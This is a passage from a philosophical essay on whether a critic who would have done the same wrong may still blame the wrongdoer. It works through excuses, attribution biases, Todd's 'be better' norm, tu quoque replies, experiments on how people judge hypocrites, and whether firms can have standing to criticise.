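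A critic's uncertainty about what he would have done is a reason for silence mainly when the wrong is small, or when somebody with a better claim to speak is likely to do so. If he does speak, he can admit that he may well have done the same, so that he does not imply a commitment he may lack. On Isserow's view the difficulty mostly disappears, since the critic has to examine only what he has done and willed, which is easier to know than what he would have done.

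### Predicting one's own conduct

Critics who honestly ask themselves what they would have done may still get the answer wrong. Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) tested something close to this in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*. They described Milgram's experiment in detail and asked people when the average participant would quit and when they themselves would. People predicted that they would quit sooner than average. Those who already knew Milgram's results predicted longer obedience from the average person than those who didn't, but they were no more pessimistic about themselves, so the gap was wider among them. They seem to have applied the results to other people but not to themselves.

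That study shows that people think they are better than average, but some of them are right. To show that they are mistaken, one has to compare their forecasts with their conduct. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning did this in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000). In one of their studies, they asked students at Cornell University about a coming charity sale of daffodils. Of the students, 83 per cent said they would buy at least one flower, and on average they expected 56 per cent of their fellow students to do so. Only 43 per cent later bought one. The students were too optimistic about others, and much more so about themselves.

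This lends some support to Piovarchy's use of base rates. As a group, the students would have predicted their own behaviour better if they had set aside their confident beliefs about themselves and used their estimate for other people. A critic who insists that he would have refused to shock the learner may be making the same mistake.

But people sometimes behave better than they predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould gave some students a maths test on which they could cheat and asked others to predict how much they would cheat on it. The students who took the test cheated less than the forecasters expected to, and showed stronger bodily signs of emotion. Teper and colleagues think forecasters fail to anticipate the feelings that hold people back when a temptation is real.

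The two results may be consistent. Buying a daffodil takes some effort, and people can easily imagine making the effort and then not bother. Cheating feels bad at the time, and a person imagining it calmly may underestimate how bad. Milgram's experiment had elements of both. Pressing the switch distressed many subjects, but to stop they had to interrupt the experiment and defy the man running it. So we cannot tell from either study how far to correct a critic's forecast of what he would have done there. But the studies do suggest that his confidence is weak evidence, even when he is sincere.

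### What a record of resistance shows

A critic's past conduct under similar pressure is better evidence. One of Milgram's subjects, whom he called Jan Rensaleer, was an engineer who had lived through the Nazi occupation of the Netherlands. First Things' *Authority and the pretence of autonomy* recounts that he stopped after 255 volts, regretted having gone so far, and refused to put the responsibility on the experimenter. The other subjects' obedience did not surprise him. If Rensaleer had condemned them, they could not have told him that he would have gone to the end too, but they could have replied that he had pressed 17 switches, seven of them after the learner began complaining about his heart.

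Most critics have been tested only in other situations, and their record there is weaker evidence of what they would have done than they may think. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 35 people in a hundred would refuse in Milgram's laboratory, and that four fifths of them have at some time stood up to an overbearing boss, as have two fifths of the rest. Then 28 refusers and 26 others have done so. Someone who has stood up to a boss therefore has a 52 per cent chance of being a refuser, which is well above 35 per cent but too low for him to be confident that he would have refused.

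The estimate would be higher if the earlier test had been more like the later one. In one of Milgram's variations, two other "teachers", played by actors, refused to go on, and most subjects then defied the experimenter too. Someone who once resisted with that kind of support has shown little about what he would do alone. Most people also refused to go on shocking a friend or relative, but this is weak evidence that they would have refused to go on shocking a stranger.

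It also matters whether the critic stopped or only objected. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'* describes Hollander's work on more than a hundred of the recordings, in which he identified six ways that subjects resisted the experimenter. People who eventually obeyed also used some of them. So a critic who remembers arguing with his boss before giving in has evidence that he was reluctant, as were many of the people who went to 450 volts.

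## When "anyone would have done the same" is an excuse

Suppose Daniel criticises Ruth for signing the accounts, and she answers that anyone would have done the same. She could mean that signing was so hard to avoid that she deserves little blame. She could mean that Daniel should go easier on her because he has no idea what that night was like. Or she could mean that Daniel would have signed too, so he has no right to criticise her.

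It helps to ask which critics the reply would work against. If Ruth has an excuse, it works against every critic, including an accountant who would certainly have refused to sign. If she is complaining that Daniel is hasty or harsh, her reply works against any hasty or harsh critic, but it stops working against Daniel once he has found out what happened and calmed down. If she is disputing his standing, it works only against critics who would have signed, however calm and well informed they are. People in a quarrel seldom separate these points, so a reply that seems to show that the critic lacks standing may in fact work because it offers an excuse.

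### Excuses and justifications

A driver who speeds to get a bleeding passenger to hospital may also say that anyone would have done the same. He is offering a justification, because he denies that he did anything wrong. Someone who offers an excuse, as Isserow explains it, admits the wrong but claims to be less responsible for it. Excuses also differ from exemptions, which cover people who lack the capacities that responsibility requires, such as a small child who makes a rude remark about a guest's figure.

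Most excuses show that someone lacked control or did not know what she was doing. In one of Isserow's examples, a jogger who has just heard that a relative is ill runs past an old man struggling to pick up his wallet. She sees him but is too distracted to realise he needs help, so she is plausibly not to blame. In another, Jill is celebrating her promotion when a colleague says she got it because the boss finds her sexy. He often makes such remarks, and this time she throws her shoe at his head. Isserow thinks Jill has a partial excuse, which makes her less blameworthy but does not clear her. She fully intended to keep her temper, but rage made that extremely difficult.

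Isserow contrasts Jill with someone who simply gives in to the temptation to throw a shoe. Giving in would be understandable, but that wouldn't excuse it. Many people would give in to the same temptation, so "anyone would have done the same" can be true of both, although only Jill has an excuse.

An excuse also fails if the person is to blame for the condition she appeals to. In Isserow's example, Linda puts on lipstick while driving and hits a child. She does not know the child is there, but only because she has chosen to take her eyes off the road. Ruth's tiredness counts in her favour if her manager kept her at work until midnight, but much less if she had put the job off for a fortnight.

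### How common the wrong is

How much blame a person deserves doesn't depend on how he compares with others, as a student's mark does when a teacher grades on a curve. If all twelve people in an office pad their expenses, each has knowingly taken money and could have written down the true figure, so each deserves as much blame as if the other eleven were honest. Rare behaviour can also be excusable. Hardly anyone insults his host because somebody has drugged his drink, but a man who did so would have an excellent excuse.

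Still, when many people fail in the same way, that can be evidence that they have an excuse. If everyone in the office sincerely believed that the firm allowed generous claims, the rules were probably unclear. If every nurse on a ward makes the same slip at the end of a double shift, exhaustion is the likely cause. The confusion or exhaustion excuses them, and the number of people who failed is only evidence of it.

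Levy observes in *Does Situationism Excuse?* that people often call something an explanation and not an excuse, but that few of them understand the difference. If a new employee starts padding his expenses because everyone around him does, their behaviour explains his. It excuses him only if it affected what he knew or could control, for instance because his colleagues told him that this was how the firm topped up low salaries.

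Whether difficulty excuses a failure also depends on where the difficulty comes from. A miser may find it agonising to repay a debt, but few creditors would accept that as an excuse, because the difficulty comes from his caring too much about his money and too little about what he owes. Ruth's failure is more excusable if her difficulty came from exhaustion or fright than if it came from caring little whether the accounts were honest.

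### What a person was able to do

We could judge excuses more easily if we knew whether a situation had reduced someone's capacity to avoid doing wrong. Piovarchy examines how to find this out in practice and criticises several familiar methods. They include asking what people would have done in other circumstances, asking whether the behaviour is understandable, looking at how many people do the same, and comparing the wrongdoer with a reasonable person.

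These methods could mislead. What someone would do is different from what he is able to do. Samuel, the shop owner who regrets that there is nothing nearby worth stealing, would shoplift whenever he got the chance, but he is able not to. Base rates have the same weakness. Most drivers may break the speed limit on an empty road even though all of them could slow down, and if only one passenger in a hundred panics in a stuck lift, she may still be unable to help it. A jealous husband's cruelty may be easy to understand yet entirely within his control. The standard of a reasonable person is based on what we may expect of people in general, and a particular person may be unable to meet it.

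Piovarchy proposes instead that we should think a factor impeded people's capacities when this best explains a change in their pattern of responses. Suppose that accountants query an odd figure nine times in ten during the day but only four times in ten after fourteen hours at work. They presumably care as much about honest accounts at midnight as at noon. The best explanation is that exhaustion made it harder for them to notice the problem or act on it, so those who sign at midnight have at least a partial excuse. Now suppose the rate falls just as far when the firm pays a bonus for every set of accounts signed. The best explanation then is that many accountants looked away because the bonus gave them a motive to.

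This method improves on counting how many people fail, because it takes into account why they fail. But we cannot tell from the rates alone which explanation is best. An overbearing manager might frighten a junior so badly that she cannot think, or he might only make refusing unpleasant, and the same number of juniors might sign in either case. So one can dispute Piovarchy's conclusion that the subjects of many situationist experiments are mostly excused. Someone who thinks the subjects found refusing awkward, but were quite able to do it, will excuse them less.

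### Why observers miss excuses

Most critics are badly placed to judge others' failures, which is why Isserow thinks people regularly break the procedural norms of evidence and proportion. Her argument applies to critics whether or not they would have done the same.

She relies on the actor-observer asymmetry, a tendency to explain one's own behaviour by the situation and other people's by something about them. Much of her evidence concerns observers. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer, and asked them to estimate the writer's true opinion of Castro on a scale from 10 (strong opposition) to 70 (strong support). Students who were told that the writer had chosen which side to argue gave average estimates of 59.6 for a pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for an anti-Castro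 one. Others were told that the instructor had assigned the side, which should have made the essay a poor guide to the writer's opinions, but their average estimates were still 44.1 for a pro-Castro essay and 22.9 for an anti-Castro one.

So the readers made some allowance for the instructions, which halved the gap, but they probably didn't allow enough. Jones and Harris found much the same in a second experiment with 97 students, which used a draft speech for a college debate instead of an essay. They had some readers first write a speech of their own on an assigned side. This made no systematic difference to the readers' estimates, which suggests that critics who have felt the same pressure may not automatically allow for it.

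The readers may not have been as unreasonable as they look. Isserow describes the sides as assigned at random, but the students read that an instructor or debating adviser had chosen the sides, and an adviser might give a debater the side that suits him. Jones and Harris also considered that a competent pro-Castro essay might show familiarity with pro-Castro arguments. In their third experiment, students heard a speech about racial segregation by someone who had been given a list of arguments, and the content of the speech still strongly affected what they thought he believed. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations* notes that researchers have replicated the basic effect for more than 30 years, mostly with American students. The effect is well established, but it concerns opinions, and none of the supposed authors had done anything wrong.

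The second study Isserow cites comes closer to judgements of guilt. Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, had 85 students act as jurors and read the transcript of a murder trial. The transcript contained a confession obtained under high pressure, one obtained under low pressure, or no confession. The jurors recognised that the high-pressure confession was less voluntary and reported that it influenced them less. Yet it raised the conviction rate even when they regarded it as coerced. These jurors had noticed the pressure but weighed it wrongly, which fits awkwardly with Isserow's emphasis on failing to notice circumstances, although she accepts that other mechanisms contribute.

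Flick and Schweitzer's *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* (2021) is the study that deals most directly with blame. They asked 360 people about an imaginary car accident, varying whether the participant or a stranger was driving and whether the conditions were good or bad. Participants blamed the circumstances more when conditions were bad, but only if they imagined themselves, rather than a stranger, driving.

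This difference could mean that people are too hard on strangers or too easy on themselves. Isserow thinks both may be true. She points out that the readers of the Castro essays and the mock jurors were not judging themselves, yet still drew stronger conclusions about someone else than the evidence supported.

Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis, however, found that the average asymmetry between actors and observers was about zero after correcting for possible publication bias. The asymmetry did appear for negative events, but it was reversed for positive ones, where people attributed their own successes to themselves and other people's to circumstances. Isserow therefore treats the asymmetry as probably part of a wider self-serving bias. She needs only this narrower claim, because people blame each other only for bad conduct.

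Observers make allowances in some experiments. In one reported in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, people judged a man who had turned a door knob the wrong way. They gave him an average blame rating of 39 if he was under a heavy mental load at the time and 49 if he was not. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a 2026 review, describes a continuing dispute between theorists who think various biases inflate blame and others who think blamers are generally fair but short of information.

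Isserow's conclusion about evidence holds on either view, since even a fair-minded Daniel has inadequate grounds for blaming Ruth if he knows nothing about her night. Ruth can correct him by telling him about the hour and the manager if he only lacks information, but if he resembles the mock jurors, he may hear all of it, agree that she was under pressure, and still judge her just as harshly.

Daniel may also be judging Ruth by comparison with himself. Murray and Krasich (2022) propose that people blame others for negligence according to how much control they think those others have over their attention, and that they estimate this from how much control they think they have over their own. They tested the idea in four experiments with 841 people. If they are right, a critic who overrates his own vigilance will tend to blame careless people too much. Here it does matter what Daniel would have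 done. If he would have missed the fraud but is sure he would have caught it, he is judging Ruth by a standard he wrongly believes he would have met.

### Blaming first and asking afterwards

One could object that Isserow demands too much evidence. Dover suggests that reactive attitudes can prompt further communication. A man who is angry with a friend may learn from her answer that she had an excuse, or he may get an apology, and they may both learn something from a longer exchange. If expressing blame opens a conversation, perhaps a critic needs only some reason to think the other person blameworthy.

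Isserow answers with the example of someone who suspects, on weak evidence, that a friend has given away her secret. It would be more respectful, and probably more productive, to start by asking the friend whether she had happened to mention it to anybody than to accuse her of telling everyone.

This is a good answer when the other person is likely to reply honestly. It is weaker when she has already dismissed polite questions, because anger may then be the only way to make her take the matter seriously. Isserow can allow for this, since she regards the norms of evidence and proportion as strong reasons that other considerations can outweigh. Feelings are also harder to postpone than accusations. The woman with the secret may be angry before she has decided what to say. Asking a question first will not prevent her anger, although it may keep her from acting on it.

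Isserow also considers the reply that people judge those close to them well enough because they know them. A man may forgive his wife's snide remark in the car because he knows that heavy traffic makes her tense. Isserow doubts that this knowledge protects people as much as they think, since Malle's review suggests that the bias also affects judgements of intimates. She adds that misjudging strangers may be worse, because they seldom get a chance to explain. Ruth could tell a friend about her manager over dinner, but she can hardly tell everyone who reads about the collapse in a newspaper.

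### How much blame, and for whom

A partial excuse calls for milder blame. If Ruth was exhausted and under pressure, Daniel may still be annoyed with her, but less than he would be with someone who signed at ten in the morning because she wanted to get to lunch. A critic who overlooks Ruth's circumstances will tend to blame the two equally.

Isserow adds that critics should consider who is most worth blaming. Tammy, who draws up the timetable for Isserow's department, regularly schedules her to be in several places at once. Tammy is somewhat to blame, though she has outdated software and many angry academics to deal with. A colleague advises Isserow to let it go because there are worthier targets, not because her irritation is excessive. If someone is constantly indignant about timetables, people may not listen when she complains about something serious. Isserow thinks it would be better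 not to blame Tammy, though she does not think proportionate blame would wrong her.

"Anyone would have done the same" can also mean "why pick on me?" Telech and Tierney (2019), in *The Comparative Nonarbitrariness Norm of Blame*, give this question some force by defending the view that there is always a moral reason against blaming people differently for the same offence when nothing morally relevant distinguishes them, as when a parent is harder on one child than on another. On their view, if a hundred accountants signed similar accounts and Daniel is angry only with Ruth, he has to point to some morally relevant difference between her and the rest.

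Isserow doubts that the norm applies generally. Parents have to be fair to their children anyway, whereas letting Tammy off is a kindness, and doing one colleague a kindness does not oblige a person to do the same for the others. Her objection is persuasive for small favours, but less so if Daniel has chosen Ruth because he dislikes her. Either way, Ruth's complaint is about how Daniel distributes his blame, and she could make it even if he would never have signed.

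### What is left for standing

Much of what seems right about Ruth's reply doesn't depend on whether Daniel has standing to blame her. If most accountants would have signed, refusing was perhaps harder than it looks from outside. Daniel has particularly good reason to think it was harder if he knows that he cares about honest accounts and learns that he would have signed too. He should then blame her less, or at least ask her about that night before blaming her.

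Suppose Daniel makes every correction these norms require. He asks Ruth what happened, gives proper weight to the hour and the manager, and is left with the mild annoyance she still deserves. He tells her that he would probably have signed too, and that they would both have been at fault. She then seems to have nothing left to object to. If so, her original complaint was about his ignorance or harshness, not about his right to criticise her.

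Samuel, by contrast, is furious with a shoplifter but would shoplift himself if he could. Suppose the thief had no excuse, Samuel has a clear recording of the theft, and his fury is no greater than the offence deserves. He breaks no rule about evidence or proportion, but his outrage still seems out of place. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* reports that people's view of a critic's standing depends heavily on the critic's moral commitment. That finding matches the reaction to Samuel, though it cannot show that the reaction is correct.

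The procedural norms therefore explain most of the intuition in cases like Ruth's, where the wrongdoer was under real pressure and the critic has underestimated it. Those are also the cases where people most naturally say that anyone would have done the same. The norms explain very little when the wrong was easy to avoid and the critic would have committed it because he does not care.

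## Criticism that does not depend on having done better

Samuel's fury at the shoplifter seems out of place, but nobody would object if he gave the recording to the police or warned the shopkeeper next door about the man. Criticism includes several acts, and a condition on one may not apply to the others. Daniel could respond in at least six ways to Ruth's signing the accounts, even if he would probably have signed them himself.

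### Six things Daniel could do

He could be indignant with her. Philosophers who write about standing mostly have this response in mind, and his own likely failure threatens it more than the others, at least if he would have signed because he cares little about honest accounts.

He could judge that she was wrong to sign, and say so. Todd (2023), in *Let's See You Do Better*, holds that no rule of standing applies to saying that someone is blameworthy. Todd compares this to a man blaming the weather for an empty party. It would be comical to tell the man that he is in no position to blame anything because he forgot to send the invitations to his last party. He is only naming the cause, and he can do that even if his own mistakes have ruined other parties.

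But saying that an act is wrong often also suggests that the speaker blames those who do it. Todd repeats Tognazzini's story of telling his partner that, according to the philosopher Peter Singer, everyone should give at least 10 per cent of their salary to charity. The partner asked whether Singer gives that much, which he does. The question was natural because a person who tells others what they ought to do seems to be blaming those who don't do it. A speaker can cancel this suggestion by adding that he doesn't give that much either and isn't blaming anyone. The disclaimer has to be sincere, since someone who says it with a sneer is still blaming people.

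Daniel could simply report the facts: the late hour, the odd figure, the manager's order and the signature. These facts are the same whatever he would have done. His character matters only if his listeners have to take his word for what happened, but they can check the signature themselves.

He could warn the firm's other clients that its accounts may be unreliable. They need to know this, whatever his own weaknesses. But if he also invites them to bring their business to him, he implies that his own firm would have caught the fraud. That is false if his juniors sign whatever their managers put in front of them, and clients who switch may be no safer. In that case, they also need to know that he would probably have failed too.

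If Daniel had lent the company money, he could demand that Ruth's firm compensate him. His claim would be based on his loss, much as the traveller's complaint is based on her having been left at the airport. He could make this demand even under Roadevin's rule about unpaid moral debts, because what he would have done has harmed nobody.

Finally, he could give advice. He could, for instance, advise a new junior to query any figure she cannot explain. This advice is as good as it would be from a braver man. It may be better, because someone who knows he would have given in is more likely to suggest a precaution, such as never signing accounts after ten at night, than to tell her to be brave. But if she wants to know how to stand up to a manager, she should probably ask somebody who has done it.

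### The be better norm

Todd also thinks that a condition of standing applies to some non-moral criticism. In his main example, two teenagers, Lucy and Dan, are in an art class where everyone has to draw a dragon. Dan arrives late, glances at Lucy's poor drawing and says, "Nice dragon Lucy!" She challenges him to do better. If he then draws a splendid dragon, his criticism stands, but if his dragon is as bad as hers, he has to take it back. Drawing badly isn't immoral, so Dan is not morally blaming Lucy, but whether he may criticise her still seems to depend on how well he draws.

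Todd concludes that criticism in general is subject to what he calls the be better norm: one may criticise an agent *x* with respect to a standard *s* only if one is better than *x* with respect to *s*. The word "agent" is needed because nobody has to be better than a painting in order to criticise the painting. He then derives the non-hypocrisy condition on blame:

1. One may criticise an agent with respect to a standard only if one is better than that agent with respect to it.
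2. To blame someone is to criticise her with respect to a moral standard.
3. One may therefore blame someone only if one is better than she is with respect to the moral standard in question.

Owen may not blame Olivia because he is no better than she is at disposing of litter. This simple explanation differs from Fritz and Miller's in what it implies about critics who also blame themselves. Todd imagines two vegetarians who both give in and order meat on the same day. One of them can calmly say that they both did wrong, but she cannot call the other a "contemptible animal killer", however terrible she feels about her own meal. That outburst sounds wrong, but it would sound nearly as bad coming from a lifelong vegetarian, so the abusive language must be part of the reason.

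To explain why people care whether their critics can do better, Todd suggests that Dan would notice the faults in Lucy's dragon but overlook the same faults in his own only if he were keen to find fault with others. Todd also allows that the norm may have no deeper explanation.

Whether Sam may blame Sally depends on what "better" means. If it means having a better record, Sam qualifies. But Todd also discusses a baseball player, Taylor, who misses a game and later mocks his teammate Chase for striking out three times in it. Chase can reply that Taylor could have done no better. Todd thinks this is a proper challenge, even if nobody can settle it, because he thinks that to be better is just to be someone who could have done better, in the relevant sense of "could". Taylor's success against similar pitches would count in his favour, but what he might have achieved after years of professional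 training would not.

This test is hard to transfer to moral cases. A batter is normally trying to hit the ball, so what he could do and what he would do are nearly the same. Sam could easily have kept the cigarette butt in the car, but so could Sally, and so could Owen every time he littered. If being able to do better were enough, even Owen could blame people for littering. If the critic must be someone who would have done better, Sam fails and the norm leads to the Symmetry View. The be better norm therefore cannot settle whether untested critics have standing until somebody decides whether to compare records or dispositions.

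Todd's earlier commitment account does not fit the dragon case, since Dan may be fully committed to drawing good dragons and still draw a bad one. Todd suggests that the two accounts nonetheless agree about morality, because morality never requires more than a person can control. Someone fully committed to not lying would therefore not lie, and anyone who fails to meet a moral standard lacks commitment to it. But this view requires much more commitment than his earlier account did. It also implies that nobody who gives in to temptation was really committed to resisting it, which is hard to believe of people who struggle and sometimes fail.

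### Critics who cannot do better

People often criticise films, meals and politicians without being able to do better themselves. Todd discusses a scene from the 1940 film *Edison, the Man*, in which Thomas Edison tells a workman that a spring is too strong and will not work. The workman says he would like to see Edison make a better one, and Edison replies that a fellow can tell a bad egg without being able to lay one. Todd agrees, provided that Edison is only pointing out a problem with the spring and not criticising the workman.

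In a harder case, Charlie, a teacher, tells his friend Pavel, a professional kitchen fitter, that the cupboard doors are crooked and the tiles uneven. Pavel cannot defend himself by saying that Charlie would have done it worse. Todd thinks Charlie's real criticism is that Pavel is passing off amateurish work as professional. Charlie doesn't do that, so he is better than Pavel by the standard he is applying. He might have admired the same tiles if an apprentice had laid them for practice.

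This reply is ingenious, but it makes the norm difficult to test, because whenever an incompetent critic seems entitled to criticise, one can look for a narrower standard by which he does better. Todd considers a simpler option, which is to apply the norm only to peers, meaning people subject to the same expectations. Lucy and Dan are peers, and Charlie and Pavel are not. Todd accepts this narrower rule but thinks it follows from the general one.

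A blog post with almost the same title as Todd's paper, *Let's See You Do Better!* (2024), objects that people sometimes have a responsibility to criticise. A citizen does not have to be better at politics than an official to criticise him for abusing his power. Todd could treat her like Charlie, since she has not abused any office. But suppose the official took bribes and she would have done the same in his job. If "better" concerns dispositions, she fails the test, but it would be absurd to require her to keep quiet about corruption.

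Distinguishing blame from other kinds of criticism removes much of the difficulty. Someone who would have taken bribes herself can still reveal an official's bribes, call them wrong and urge people to vote him out. Only her indignation is in doubt. But sometimes a neutral statement is not enough. Suppose a short-tempered headmaster sees a teacher humiliate a pupil. The pupil needs to see that somebody is angry on his behalf, and a calm remark about school policy might sound indifferent. The headmaster should probably show his anger, even if he has done the same himself. Fritz and Miller's view leaves room for such exceptions.

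*Let's See You Do Better!* also offers another explanation of the retort, that people use it when a critic underestimates how hard the task is. Todd admits that it sometimes has this meaning, but he describes a batter who has just struck out and then criticises a teammate for striking out against the same pitcher. The batter knows exactly how hard the task is and his criticism is still strange, so underestimating the difficulty is not the whole explanation.

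### Why hypocrisy does not make a criticism false

Logicians call the reply "you do it too" a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), and textbooks usually class it as a fallacy. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, gives the example of a father who smokes and tells his son not to, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive. The son answers that his father smokes too, which is true but does not make cigarettes any less harmful.

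Aikin thinks the father's habit can still matter indirectly. If the son has only his father's word that smoking is harmful, he may reasonably wonder whether his father believes it. An adviser's failure to follow his own advice can also be evidence that the advice is too hard to follow. But these inferences work only if the adviser fails regularly, in similar circumstances, and at about the time he gives the advice. A vegetarian who once ate a plate of ribs was weak, but she may be sincere. The father's habit also stops mattering once the son has read the medical evidence himself.

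The reply "you would do the same" is harder to assess, because it concerns something that has not happened. In *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*, Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011) propose asking whether the imagined change of circumstances would distort the critic's judgement or improve it. Someone who opposes the death penalty might demand it if her own child were murdered, but grief would distort her sense of proportion, so this is no argument against her present view. A football fan who denies that his team plays dirty might admit it if he supported no team. That is relevant, because his loyalty is distorting his judgement now. Politicians who want severe penalties for minor offences at school might soften if they knew what the pupils' lives were like.

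Daniel's case gives a mixed result on this test. If he had been in Ruth's office at midnight, he might have thought signing was acceptable, but only because he was tired and under pressure. This gives him no reason to change his mind about whether signing was wrong. But he would also have learned how hard it was to refuse, which is relevant to how much he should blame her.

Another example from Anderson and colleagues comes close to the Symmetry View. A general who has illegally firebombed civilians asks whether the enemy's army would have behaved differently. They take her to assume that people have no moral claim against others for doing what they would have done themselves. They reject this assumption because what someone would do can differ from what she endorses. They also point out that the civilians would not deserve to be bombed even if their army would have done the same. This second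 point is decisive against the general, since she is guessing about the army's conduct and her victims were civilians.

Christoph Lumer, commenting on Anderson and colleagues, doubts that any position reliably produces correct moral judgements. He observes that they treat emotional involvement as a distortion in the case of the murdered child but require empathy in the case of the schools. He would treat "you would say something different" as an invitation to reconsider, not as an argument that the critic is wrong. This seems right, and if Ruth thinks Daniel has judged her too quickly, she only needs to invite him to reconsider.

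### Better than silence, but second best

If a hypocrite's criticism can be true and do some good, perhaps he should make it. Dover and Bell use this thought to argue against a general norm prohibiting hypocritical criticism. Upadhyaya agrees that hypocritical blame is often better than silence but still thinks it is wrong. He adapts an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a man risks his life by entering a burning building and finds a baby and a caged parrot. He could carry out both, but he takes only the parrot because carrying both would be awkward. He was entitled to stay outside, and saving a parrot is better than saving nothing. But once he was inside, it was wrong to leave the baby, because he could have saved it with little extra effort.

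Upadhyaya thinks hypocritical blame has the same structure. In one example, Blake, who has publicly insulted someone over his caste, rebukes a woman for a racist insult. When she mentions what he did, he admits it but tells her to stop changing the subject. His rebuke may lead her to apologise, so it is better than nothing, but he could have offered to talk about both insults. They might then have worked out together how to apologise without humiliating their victims again. She would probably have been less defensive, and thinking about his own case might have helped him judge hers in proportion. Blake therefore owes her a willingness to discuss his insult as well as an admission of it.

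The comparison exaggerates the stakes, since refusing a conversation is far less serious than leaving a baby in a fire. Discussing both faults can also do harm if it distracts from the victim who is still waiting for an apology. Upadhyaya allows that the consequences sometimes excuse the critic, for example when an admission could send him to prison. He also cites Lippert-Rasmussen's suggestion that silence can be hypocritical, in which case a hypocrite may also lack the standing to keep quiet.

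Upadhyaya's argument is about people who have done similar wrongs and so have similar duties to apologise, make amends and reform. Daniel has nothing to apologise for, but he has reason to make sure he never signs accounts like these, and Ruth knows better than he does how someone comes to sign them. Talking about his own weakness would also be easier for him than it is for Blake, because he would not be confessing to anything he had done. If Ruth asks him what he would have done that night, he has little excuse for refusing to discuss it.

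### How people react to an admission

Experiments suggest that an admission can make criticism much more acceptable. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation falsely signals that they behave well. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people in the first study read about wrongs such as cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only when they did not know how that character behaved. In a second study, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

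The third study, with 451 participants, compared three kinds of wrongdoer. In one story, a woman discusses illegal music downloads with a friend and soon afterwards illegally downloads some music herself. Participants rated the characters on a scale where higher was more favourable. Across the stories, they gave an average of about 45 to characters who had said nothing about their own conduct or its morality, 36 to those who had falsely denied such behaviour, and 32 to those who had condemned it. The gap between liars and hypocrites is too small to support much of a conclusion, but both were rated clearly lower than the people who had kept quiet.

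The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned something and admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. In the fifth study, hypocrites admitted to an unrelated wrong of equal seriousness, and this did not help them. Jordan and colleagues infer that an admission helps by cancelling the false signal, which supports Piovarchy's account of what is wrong with hypocritical blame. The ratings show that people stop holding the condemnation against honest hypocrites, but not whether honest hypocrites have standing to condemn. All these characters had actually done wrong, so the results apply only by analogy to a critic who admits only that he would have done wrong.

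An admission works less well if it seems to lower the standard. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants. The studies compared people who said it is never okay to lie with people who said it is sometimes okay, when both then told equivalent lies. Participants were often harsher on the people who had allowed some lying, although only the others had contradicted themselves. In the first five studies, the difference in moral ratings ranged from about a third to seven tenths of a standard deviation. Participants took the absolute statement as a better sign of future honesty, even though few believed that lying is always wrong.

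Daniel would therefore do better to say that he would probably have signed and that it would have been wrong. This admits a weakness but keeps the standard, whereas saying that these situations are complicated seems to relax it. However, this is only advice about how to be heard. If the standard does have exceptions, he should say so, even if people are then less receptive to his criticism.

Making the admission early may also help. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* hypothesises that people mostly accuse others of hypocrisy when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. If so, Ruth is likely to look for faults in Daniel as soon as he criticises her, and she will have less to find if he has already mentioned them. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Hypocrisy Trap*, honest hypocrites get less credit at first but risk losing less if someone exposes them.

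### One criticism, written three ways

Suppose that an accountants' newsletter asks Daniel to write about the collapse. He could condemn Ruth:

> Ruth saw that the figure was odd, and she signed anyway. It was disgraceful. I cannot understand how anyone who calls herself an accountant could do such a thing.

If he would have signed too, the last sentence is probably untrue, because he can understand quite well why she signed. It also implies that he is a different sort of accountant from Ruth, and he has no good reason to think so.

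He could confine himself to a report:

> Ruth signed the accounts late at night. One figure had looked odd to her, but her manager told her to stop fussing and sign. The figure concealed a fraud, and the company collapsed a month later.

None of this depends on what Daniel would have done, and a reader who distrusts him can check it. But the report leaves out the fact that signing was wrong, which a junior deciding what to do in the same position might want to know.

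Or he could make a judgement that includes himself:

> Ruth should not have signed until somebody had explained that figure. At that hour, with that manager waiting, I would probably have signed too, and I would have been wrong. Nothing in my own firm's procedures would have stopped me.

This version holds Ruth to the same standard as the first one does, without claiming that Daniel is better than she is. It also gives his readers a reason to look at their own firms' procedures. But he should write it only if he believes it. An accountant who had once refused to sign in the same situation would mislead his readers if he claimed, out of politeness, that he would have given in.

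## Organisations working under the same pressures

Suppose the accountants' newsletter prints a statement from Daniel's firm condemning Ruth's firm, instead of an article by Daniel. Ruth's firm might reply that Daniel's would have passed the same accounts. This reply makes sense only if a firm can have standing to criticise and can lose it.

### Whether a firm can have standing

Philosophers disagree about whether a firm can be morally responsible for anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, some think that only individual people can be, while others think that a corporation can be responsible independently of its members. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) discusses Christian List and Philip Pettit's argument that groups can literally believe, desire and act, which is one basis for group responsibility.

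Ray (2025), in *In Their Name*, reserves the term "corporate agent" for groups that have a rational point of view, can act, and make decisions in a way that lets them respond to moral reasons. Companies and states probably qualify, but consumers, or the people who happen to be on the same train, do not.

A company can accuse another company, demand an explanation and stop trading with it. It may be unable to feel indignation, though, and if blame is an emotion, perhaps only its staff can blame anyone. A company can also have the faults that are supposed to remove standing. Like Todd, Lippert-Rasmussen (2023, *The Beam and the Mote*) traces hypocrites' loss of standing to a lack of commitment. A company's commitment to a safety rule shows in what it spends on the rule and whether it still follows it in a busy month. A company can also make an exception of itself, as when it drops a supplier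 for missing a check that its own managers regularly miss.

If only individuals can be responsible, the statement from Daniel's firm is the work of the managers who approved it, and Ruth's firm can direct its retort at them.

### Whose record counts

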